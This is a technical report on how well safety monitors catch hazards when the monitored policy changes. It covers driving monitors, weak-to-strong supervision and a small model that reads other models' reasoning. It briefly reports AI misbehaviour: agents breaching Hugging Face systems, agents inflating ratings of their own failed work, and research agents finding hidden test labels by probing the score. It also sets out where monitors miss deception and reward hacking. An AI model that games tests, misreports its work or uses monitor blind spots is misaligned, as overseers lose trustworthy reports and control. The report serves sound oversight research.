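A robustness value calculated from past behaviour can only show harm that has already happened, so Lin and colleagues calculate it from a forecast. At each step, a neural network takes the car's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five. The monitor calculates the robustness value of the predicted path, subtracts a margin for forecasting errors, and raises an alarm if the result is below zero.

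They tested it in two simulations. In the first, a small car steered round a square corridor using 21 laser distance readings, some of which they removed or made noisy. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other car on the track encountered up to five. The hazard in both was getting too close to an obstacle, either within 0.3 metres of a wall or within 5.4 metres of another car. The controller stayed fixed in both simulations. In the corridor, though, the monitor received the car's true position, so the sensor faults affected it only by changing how the car drove. That makes the corridor test closer to a change of policy, but to one that drives worse.

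The versions they compared set the margin in different ways. The simplest version has no margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin from forecasting errors on held-out data, much as the driving company set its threshold from held-out expert cases. Robust conformal prediction, which the closest earlier monitor used, widens the margin to allow for a limited amount of distribution shift. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as errors come in. The full system also saves the cases it forecast badly, trains extra predictors on them, and picks the most suitable predictor at each moment.

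The table gives average recall and precision for the most severe version of each change. Recall, which this report calls coverage, is the share of violations that the monitor predicted. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Margin | Five readings missing: recall / precision | Noisy readings: recall / precision | Up to five other cars: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
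| Conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The full system had the highest recall throughout and usually gave close to the maximum possible warning of five steps. But with five readings missing, the adaptive margin alone did no better than the ordinary one, and nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on data from the changed conditions. A company that installed the monitor without retraining it would have missed that improvement.

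A precision of 59% means that the monitor raised about 0.7 false alarms for each violation, but the false alarm rate also depends on how common violations were. It would be 68% if half of all cases were violations and 0.7% if only 1% were. With the same error rates, precision would be far lower in ordinary driving, where hazards are rarer.

### What a guarantee under any shift covers

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new cases are similar enough to the held-out ones that their order would not matter. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a new policy breaks this assumption. The robust version tolerates some shift, but in both of Lin and colleagues' simulations, forecasting errors shifted more than it allowed, even when nobody had changed the conditions.

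Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the adaptive method, which needs no assumption about the data. Let δ be the share of steps on which the margin may turn out too small, for example 0.1. The monitor keeps a working value δₜ, and sets the margin so that it would have covered a share 1 − δₜ of past errors. After each step it updates:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

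Here eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every failure, which is the 10% target.

The long-run average failure rate cannot drift far from the target because δₜ cannot drift far. Once δₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and cannot fail, so δₜ rises again. If δₜ starts at 0.1, it can therefore fall by at most 0.105, and over T steps the failure rate can exceed the target by at most 0.105/(0.005T). This allows failures on up to 20.5% of steps in a run of 200 (41 steps), and about 10.2% in a run of 10,000. The bound holds under any shift, including a change of policy. But an infinite margin makes the monitor raise an alarm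 in every case, so after a large enough shift, the monitor may meet the guarantee by raising alarms constantly.

The guarantee also covers forecasting errors, not missed hazards. The margin can be too small on 1,000 of 10,000 steps and still exactly meet its target. If 50 of the 10,000 steps are dangerous, all 50 may be among those 1,000, and the monitor could miss every one. Forecasts tend to go wrong at hard moments. In runs where the monitor predicted no violation, Lin and colleagues found that the share of cars keeping the rule dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners, although the average stayed within the bound. The correction also arrives late, because the monitor can detect a wrong forecast only after the five steps have passed.

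A stricter average would not solve this. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that forcing the average towards its target faster than 1/√T makes the method less accurate from moment to moment in stable conditions. The fixed adjustment speed that Lin and colleagues use forces the average faster than this, so their method loses accuracy in this way. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but turning them into a bound on coverage requires a further assumption about how smoothly coverage responds to the working value.

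### Hazards and numbers that people choose

An outcome rule covers only the hazards that someone has named, so it can catch every collision or use of a forbidden file and still miss a novel hazard that ends in some other harm. Lin and colleagues' race car had to stay on the track as well as avoid other cars, but their monitor checked only the distance to other cars. It would have raised no alarm if the car had left the track with no other cars nearby. Similarly, a software agent with permission to read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger without any unauthorised access.

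The numbers in a rule often come from the source policy or from whoever trained the agent. In a 1995 study for the development of Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, engineers decided that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment to pull up. That threshold suits human pilots, but the same system might take over from an autopilot that was still in control and could safely pull up with half a second to spare.

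The network drives half a second behind the car ahead, which is 7.5 metres at 15 metres per second. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least its speed times its reaction time. That is 15 metres for the human driver, who reacts in 1 second, and 1.5 metres for the network, which reacts in 0.1 seconds. Under a 15-metre rule, the network's gap has a robustness value of −7.5, which looks like a serious violation even though the gap is five times what the network needs. The company could write the rule in terms of reaction time instead of distance. The rule would then carry over to a new driver, but someone would have to measure that driver's reaction time first.

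A test may not reveal that a limit was badly chosen. Lin and colleagues took their limits of 0.3 and 5.4 metres from the reward functions used to train the controllers, and counted an alarm as correct if the car went on to break the limit. If 5.4 metres is more room than a race car needs, some of the alarms they counted as correct were raised when the car was not in danger.

### Forecasts learned from one policy

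Lin and colleagues trained their predictor on runs by the same controller that the monitor would watch. If the driving company trained one on its human experts, the predictor would learn when people brake. It might forecast a collision when the network approaches a queue quickly, because a person who had not braked by that point usually had not noticed the queue. It might also forecast a safe stop that the network never makes. The alarms would therefore still depend on expert habits, even though the rule is about outcomes.

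Simplex avoids much of this by forecasting the trusted controller, whose behaviour is known, instead of the untrusted network. It needs the network's next action but doesn't have to predict the ones after that. Other road users are harder to forecast. Musau and colleagues assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction for a short time, which is simple but sometimes wrong. A predictor trained on real traffic may do better, but the traffic in its training data was reacting to the source policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A pedestrian may wait for a car that approaches fast but step out in front of one that slows early, so a new driving policy changes how pedestrians behave and how much distance the car should keep from them.

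## The view that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent

The driving company could have an overseer judge each case as it comes, instead of describing good conduct or harm in advance. The overseer might be a person or an older model, and might drive much worse than the network. People who think this can work rely on two separate claims. One is that checking work is often easier than doing it, so a weak overseer may be good enough as it is. The other is that a capable model can learn what a weaker teacher meant, even from labels that contain the teacher's mistakes, so the company could use the weak overseer to train a stronger one.

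### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,051 may require trying more than twenty primes. A Simplex monitor benefits from a similar difference, because comparing a car's distance to an obstacle with its stopping distance, v²/2a, takes far less skill than driving across a city. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that methods for helping people supervise capable AI typically depend on checking being easier than doing, or on splitting a problem into parts.

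An overseer may also see more than the agent's actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reader can spot a plan to break into a server without knowing how to carry it out. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's later analysis indicated that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

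How much easier it is to check work than to produce it depends on what the checker has to establish. One multiplication is enough to confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97. But Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably judge to be safe. The code might do everything the user asked and still contain one flaw that lets an intruder in. Finding that flaw may take as much skill as writing the code, and confirming that there is none requires understanding all of it.

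### Models marking their own proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared checking mathematical solutions with producing them. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps, in a project that took more than 500 hours, and judged 1,080 (58%) correct. They counted a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake.

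Each model then marked its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that, on all but a few problems, the model agreed with the experts' marks on a larger share of steps than it had got right. They take this as some grounds for optimism that a verifier can be less powerful than the model it checks.

However, the comparison sets a low bar. A verifier that marks every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so the two shares are equal even though it checks nothing. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, this verifier scores 60%. A verifier that catches one of the four errors and raises no false alarms scores 70%, although it misses the other three.

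Separate rates for correct and incorrect steps are more informative. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary and harmonic averages of these two rates for each verifier over all 200 solutions, and the rates can be calculated from them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of the correct steps but caught only about 44% of the errors. A monitor with those rates would raise false alarms on about 3% of correct steps and miss about 56% of errors. The older GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the errors, and Llama-3.3-70B about 10%. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 87% across the two rates.

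The better verifiers were generally also better at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This counts against the view that a weak overseer is enough. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single value and then treated it as true for all values. A human expert objected to this step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it.

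A model that marks its own work is as skilled as the agent it checks, so the comparison does not test a weaker overseer. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, largely missed the errors in the stronger models' solutions when it marked them. A model that marks its own work may also overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been subtle. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) reports a clearer case of bias, in which agents mostly rated their own work 4 or 5 even when it had failed.

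A weaker verifier can make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer. The harmonic mean for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, rose from 60% to 71% with longer reasoning. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts made almost no difference.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

The claim about learning from weak labels needs a separate test. Suppose an older model labels thousands of driving clips as safe or hazardous, and the company trains a more capable model on those labels. If the older model mislabels 20% of clips at random, the correct label is still the more likely one for every clip, so the new model would make no mistakes if it learned the most likely label for each type of clip. But if the older model mistakes every pale trailer for open sky, the new model can match its labels more closely by learning the same mistake.

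Real errors usually follow some pattern, so the outcome depends on whether the student learns the intended concept more easily than it learns the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI argue that the intended concept is plausibly easier to learn when the student is a large language model, because the model has already learned a great deal from its general training and the labels may only need to bring out that knowledge. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its teacher.

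Their experiment uses three models. Researchers first train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to show how well it could have done, which they call the strong ceiling. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is:

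performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero, and a worse one gets a negative score.

The share of the performance gap that a student recovers becomes erratic when the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling model is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the ceiling model was less than a tenth of a percentage point better than the supervisor, so a student that beat the supervisor by only 0.82 points recovered about 1,000% of the gap.

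Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the student from copying mistakes, by adding an auxiliary confidence loss to its training. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's predicted probability, f_w is the supervisor's label, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy, CE, measures how badly a prediction fits a label, and α is the weight given to f̂. The research group EleutherAI points out that this is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of f_w and f̂.

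Suppose the student gives a clip a 0.9 probability of being hazardous, while the supervisor gives it 0.3. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3, and so towards classifying the clip as safe. With α = 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep classifying it as hazardous. The method works only if the student tends to be right when it confidently disagrees, because the method also reinforces confident mistakes.

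### Results on language, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly all settings, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied widely by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Confidence loss raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
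| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 40% or more when the models were close in size | Training a series of gradually larger models helped, especially with large gaps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to monitoring because it involves judging an AI assistant's output. It also had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues could reach 30 to 40% only by also using correct labels to choose when to stop training, which they acknowledge is cheating.

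The students did copy some mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share a mistake on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once.

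### What later work confirmed and overturned

EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect on 21 language datasets, with a student of 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. The confidence loss has less support. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found only a slight benefit. These findings are consistent with the 2023 result, because Burns and colleagues saw large improvements only when the student was far larger than the supervisor.

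Later work overturned the impression that students almost always beat their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on clean photographs and had it label corrupted ones for a stronger student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. The experiment changed the environment, in this case the images, and involved no agent. Jeon and colleagues improved the results by combining several weak supervisors and learning during training which of them to trust.

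Le and colleagues tested reward models trained on one set of human preferences and then used to judge answers from another. They describe existing methods as fragile under this change, but their results for ordinary training are mixed. The student, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, did at least as well as that supervisor in 23 of 24 transfers to a new dataset, though its lead was often only a point or two. On test data from the same source as its training data, it did worse than the supervisor in 3 of 12 cases. On the new datasets, students fell about 6 points short of the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, but Le and colleagues attribute only about 1 of these points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall came from the ceiling model's own trouble with transfer, despite its correct labels. The datasets differed in their questions, answers and annotators, so we cannot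 tell from the study which difference mattered most.

Performance on preference data has improved considerably since 2023, at least for small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement in a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

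Filtering the supervisor's labels can also help. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels most likely to be right. On multiple-choice questions, the supervisor scored 52.6% and the student trained on its filtered labels scored 87.1%, about the same as a student trained on correct labels (87.0%). The filter requires correct labels from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

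The same experiment shows a weakness in the standard measure, which credits the student for ability it had before training. Before training on any labels, the student scored 79.4%. By the formula that Burns and colleagues use, it had already recovered (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 78%, of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score, so their recovery figures are not comparable with those from 2023.

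### A strong student is not a weak monitor

In these experiments, the weak model supplies labels, and researchers score the strong model trained on them. None of the experiments tests a weak monitor watching a strong agent. A fixed monitor corresponds to the weak supervisor, whose accuracy does not change. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student reaches its 80% ceiling, the recovery is 100%, but the supervisor still scores 60%. It could score even lower on cases that a stronger agent produces.

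The company could instead use the student as its monitor. This overseer would perhaps be as capable as the network, and it would be trained on labels from a trusted source. But the company would still have to check whether the student had learned the intended concept. EleutherAI argues that this requires correct labels from a source more reliable than ordinary human supervision, which may not be available in the cases where a weak overseer most needs help.

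Novel hazards are a particular concern. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong student model can become confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots. A student that already knows what trailers look like might correct a teacher that mistakes them for sky, or it might learn the mistake and make it with more confidence. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, the student can be better or worse than its teacher, depending on factors such as the amount of noise.

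Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their results may overstate how well humans could supervise more capable models. Models that learn from human writing may become very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. Many of the test tasks had also probably appeared in some form in the models' general training data, and skills that no human has demonstrated may be harder to bring out.

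### A small monitor for other models' reasoning

The *OwlSight* experiments come closer to testing a fixed monitor. Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read another model's written reasoning and decide whether it shows a behaviour that the user describes. The description may be specific, such as whether a hint from an authority pushed the model towards answer B, or general, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. They used 8,796 pieces of reasoning for training and 15,971 for the main test.

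The score is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, the share of positive cases that the monitor flags and the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. If the positive cases are hazards, this is:

score = coverage × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of hazards and raises false alarms in 10% of safe cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which Yan and colleagues would report as 72. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 25. But a score of 72 could also mean catching 72% of hazards with no false alarms, or catching every hazard with a false alarm rate of 28%, which in the driving example would cause about 28,000 false alarms per 100,000 cases.

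With specific descriptions, OwlSight averaged 70 over 11 behaviours, slightly above the 68 of Qwen3.8-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model. With general descriptions, it led by 67 to 55. These averages suggest that special training can make up for small size. However, results varied by behaviour. With specific descriptions, OwlSight scored 97 for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), 93 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules), 86 for sabotage, 49 for deception and 18 for reward hacking, and larger models did better on the last three.

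Yan and colleagues then tested OwlSight on reasoning from two models absent from its training data, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. They kept the descriptions and the threshold the same, so only the policy, the model that produced the reasoning, changed. The table gives the scores for specific and general descriptions, along with the main test's scores for categories of the same name, where they exist.

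| Behaviour | Main test: specific / general | Kimi-K2.6: specific / general | GLM-5.3-Flash: specific / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a particular skill | 76 / 72 | 82 / 85 | 76 / 82 |
| Sycophancy | 78 / 79 | 86 / 85 | 76 / 88 |
| Following instructions | 39 / 39 | 38 / 33 | 15 / 16 |
| Reasoning process in maths and science | – | 63 / 63 | 64 / 59 |

Most scores did not fall much, and some were higher than in the main test. The exception was instruction following with GLM-5.3-Flash, where the score fell by more than half. The combined score does not show whether the monitor missed more cases or raised more false alarms. The transfer test left out sabotage, deception, reward hacking and jailbreaks, so it provides no evidence about whether the monitor would recognise them in an unfamiliar model's reasoning.

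An unfamiliar model is not necessarily a stronger one. Yan and colleagues chose Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash because they were new to the monitor, and did not rank them by ability against the models that produced the training data. A less capable model with an unusual writing style could be harder to monitor than a more capable one whose reasoning resembles the training data. The good transfer scores therefore show that OwlSight still works after some changes of policy, but not that it will keep working as the models it monitors become more capable.

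## The view that a monitor must be tested again with every new policy

Some of OwlSight's scores changed when it read an unfamiliar model's reasoning. Safety engineers had an explanation for this long before language models existed. They argue that a monitor's error rate depends on the policy it oversees, so a company that replaces the policy has to measure the rate again.

This view rules out an attractive short cut. A company could test its driver to find out how often it gets into danger, test the monitor separately to find out what share of dangers it catches, and combine the results:

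accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

The accident rate can be calculated by multiplying the driver's hazard rate by the share of hazards the monitor misses, but only if that share comes from tests with the same driver. If the driver causes one hazard every 1,000 km and the monitor catches 90% of them, the company would expect one accident every 10,000 km. Measuring the two factors takes much less driving than waiting for enough accidents to count. The company could also retrain the driver every week and measure only the hazard rate again. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

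### Coverage as a weighted sum

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which a checker looks for errors in a main program's output. In one example, the program calculates the sine of an angle x. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is above 1 or clearly larger than x, since neither can be right for a positive angle. At x = 1, where the correct answer is about 0.84, the checker catches a faulty program that returns 1.3 but misses one that returns 0.5. The same checker could therefore catch every error from one faulty program and none from another. Popov and Strigini conclude that nobody can define a checker's coverage, meaning the share of errors it catches, without specifying the program, or at least a range of possible programs.

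In their model, the checker either detects a given error in a given situation or does not, and coverage is the average over all the errors the program makes. If we group a policy's hazards into types, the same average becomes:

coverage under π = Σₖ sₖ(π) × rₖ

Here sₖ(π) is the share of policy π's hazards that are of type k, and rₖ is the monitor's detection rate for that type. Unlike the detection rates, the shares depend on the policy.

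Suppose a monitor catches 90% of type A hazards, such as closing too fast on the car ahead, and 30% of type B hazards, such as turning across a cyclist. Over the same distance, the old policy produces 80 hazards of type A and 20 of type B, while the new policy produces 20 of type A and 40 of type B. The last row of the table shows a policy that avoids 60 of the old policy's type A hazards but is otherwise the same.

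| Policy | Type A | Type B | Total hazards | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 100 | 8 + 14 = 22 | 78% |
| New | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2 + 28 = 30 | 50% |
| Old, minus 60 of type A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 60% |

The new policy is safer on its own, with 60 hazards instead of the old policy's 100, but the monitor misses 30 hazards instead of 22. A company that assumed coverage was still 78% would have expected only about 13 misses. To keep misses at 22 or fewer, the monitor would have to catch at least 38 of the new policy's 60 hazards, or about 63%.

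In the last row, coverage also falls, from 78% to 60%, but so does the number of misses. Removing hazards that the monitor was good at catching always lowers coverage, because the hard ones then make up more of the total, but it does not make the car less safe. If nₖ is the number of hazards of type k, the number of misses is the sum of nₖ(1 − rₖ), which can rise only if some type becomes more frequent or harder to detect. Popov and Strigini similarly point out that a software repair is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without causing new ones. Otherwise, it may replace an error the checker always caught with one it always misses.

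Detection rates can also change with the policy, because hazards of the same type differ. If the old policy closed too fast mostly in daylight and the new one does so mostly behind unlit trailers at night, the 90% detection rate may no longer hold. For a novel type of hazard, nobody has measured the detection rate. If novel hazards make up 10% of the new policy's total, overall coverage could lie anywhere in a range of ten percentage points, even if every other detection rate is known exactly.

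### Why testing in the right conditions is not enough

Popov and Strigini show that a company can also get the wrong answer if it measures coverage separately in each kind of weather and then averages the results, weighted by how much driving takes place in each.

Suppose half of all driving is in clear weather, where the network produces 1 hazard per 10,000 cases and the monitor catches 90% of them. The other half is in rain, where the network produces 9 hazards per 10,000 cases and the monitor catches 50%. Nine-tenths of the hazards happen in rain, so the monitor's coverage is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. Averaging by the amount of driving would give 70%. In 100,000 cases the network produces 50 hazards, and the monitor misses 23 instead of the 15 expected from 70% coverage.

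The general formula for the probability that a random case is a missed hazard is:

P(missed hazard) = E[θ](1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

In a given situation, θ is the chance that the policy produces a hazard, and C is the share of those hazards that the monitor catches. E is the average over situations. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the monitor does better where hazards are more common and negative if it does worse there. In the example, the first term is 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.00015 and the covariance is −0.00008. Subtracting the covariance from the first term gives 0.00023, or 23 in 100,000.

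The company cannot know in advance whether the covariance is positive or negative, so averaging by the amount of driving may make the monitor look better or worse than it is. The covariance also depends on the policy. It changes if another network handles rain well but struggles with low sun, even when the roads, weather and monitor stay the same.

### A driver at five stages of training

The formulas prove that a better policy can cause more accidents, but not that any real training process would produce such a policy. Terrosi and colleagues looked for the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They had found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor.

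Their driver was a single neural network that turned sensor data into driving actions. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results, and they saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked when the distance became too short.

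Each stage of the driver drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

Switching on the monitor would have changed the events it was supposed to detect. An early false alarm might slow the car enough to avoid a later crash. More generally, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded each run without the monitor and then replayed the driver's actions with it. During the replay they logged alarms but did not let the monitor brake until the last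 two seconds before the recorded crash. If the car then avoided the crash, they counted a success.

Because the scenarios and the monitor stayed the same, this is an unusually direct test of a change of policy. With twice the usual number of vehicles, the results were:

| Training stage | Driver's own crashes per km | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
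| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 | 0.8% |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's crash rate without the monitor fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per km. But coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, so the crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%, from 0.1725 to 0.204. The same thing happened in the other three settings, although in default traffic the rise was too small to mean much.

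| Traffic | Driver's own crashes per km, stages 2 and 5 | Coverage, stages 2 and 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stages 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.1200, 0.1247 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.1296, 0.1472 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.1725, 0.2040 |
| Both doubled | 0.74, 0.55 | 0.74, 0.60 | 0.1924, 0.2200 |

At stage 5, the car with the monitor crashed an average of 0.174 times per km across the four settings. Combining the stage 5 driver's own crash rate with the coverage measured at stage 2 gives a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

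With the monitor, the car was safer at stage 5 of training than at stage 1 in every setting. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen steady progress and missed that an earlier version was safer than the last.

Some kind of crash must have become more common or harder to prevent. If the driver had only learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor caught best, coverage would have fallen but crashes per km would not have risen. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the hazards left after more training may be too difficult for the monitor, but they did not count crashes by type, so we cannot tell which types were responsible.

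### False alarms with a changing driver

The false alarm rate is also a weighted average, taken over safe cases. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 0.1% of ordinary safe cases and 20% of safe merges into tight gaps. If tight merges make up 1% of the experts' safe cases, the false alarm rate is about 0.3%. If they make up 5% of the network's safe cases, the rate is about 1.1%.

The false alarm rate of Terrosi and colleagues' monitor rose from 0.4% at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5 in the two settings with doubled vehicles. It hardly changed in the other two, going from 0.5% to 0.6% in default traffic and staying at 0.5% with extra pedestrians. In both settings with doubled vehicles, the rate had already reached 0.9% by stage 2, then fell slightly by stage 5 while coverage dropped sharply. A company that watched only for a rise in false alarms would therefore have had no warning that its monitor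 was missing more crashes.

These are percentages of simulation steps, which ran at ten per second, so a rate of 0.8% means nearly five alarms per minute of safe driving, although several in a row may belong to the same event. Some may also have been useful early warnings, since any alarm more than two seconds before a crash counted as false.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accounts for this dependence by scoring the model and monitor together on three measures: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job. The lidar monitor did worse on the first two with the better driver. With twice as many vehicles, it prevented about 0.52 crashes per km at stage 2 and 0.31 at stage 5, and the number of remaining crashes rose.

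### How far the experiment supports the view

The monitor in this experiment was hand-written, whereas this report is mainly about monitors that learn from experts. A learned monitor could work better with a new policy, or it could do worse because its training examples contain only the source policy's mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor's coverage can depend on which policy is driving even when the monitor has learned nothing from a source policy.

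The driver was also very immature. Even at its best, it crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. Its faults changed quickly as it learned, and a mature driver might change less from one version to the next. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. They say the experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

Each coverage figure rests on at most 600 crashes, because each stage drove 600 scenarios per traffic setting and a run ended at the first crash. That sample is large enough to make the fall from 0.75 to 0.60 convincing, but not small differences between crash rates. The five stages also came from one training process, so they give little evidence of how often another training process would produce the same pattern.

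The simulation also left out some harm. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so its false alarms could never cause a crash, although sudden braking in real traffic can. Terrosi and colleagues note that a driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake dangerously. That would be another way for a better driver to make the car less safe.

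Evidence from language models also supports the general point. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate varied with the policy that generated the test cases. The highest rate was 23%, and Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the lowest was 0.2%.

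### When an old estimate still applies

Popov and Strigini give an example in which a coverage estimate can carry over. Cosmic rays occasionally disrupt a computer, and engineers can measure how well its checker works by exposing the computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use. If the radiation has the same mix of particles and hits the same parts, it causes more faults, but of the same kinds and in the same proportions. The coverage estimate should then hold in normal use, unless faults arrive so fast that the checker is still dealing with one when the next occurs.

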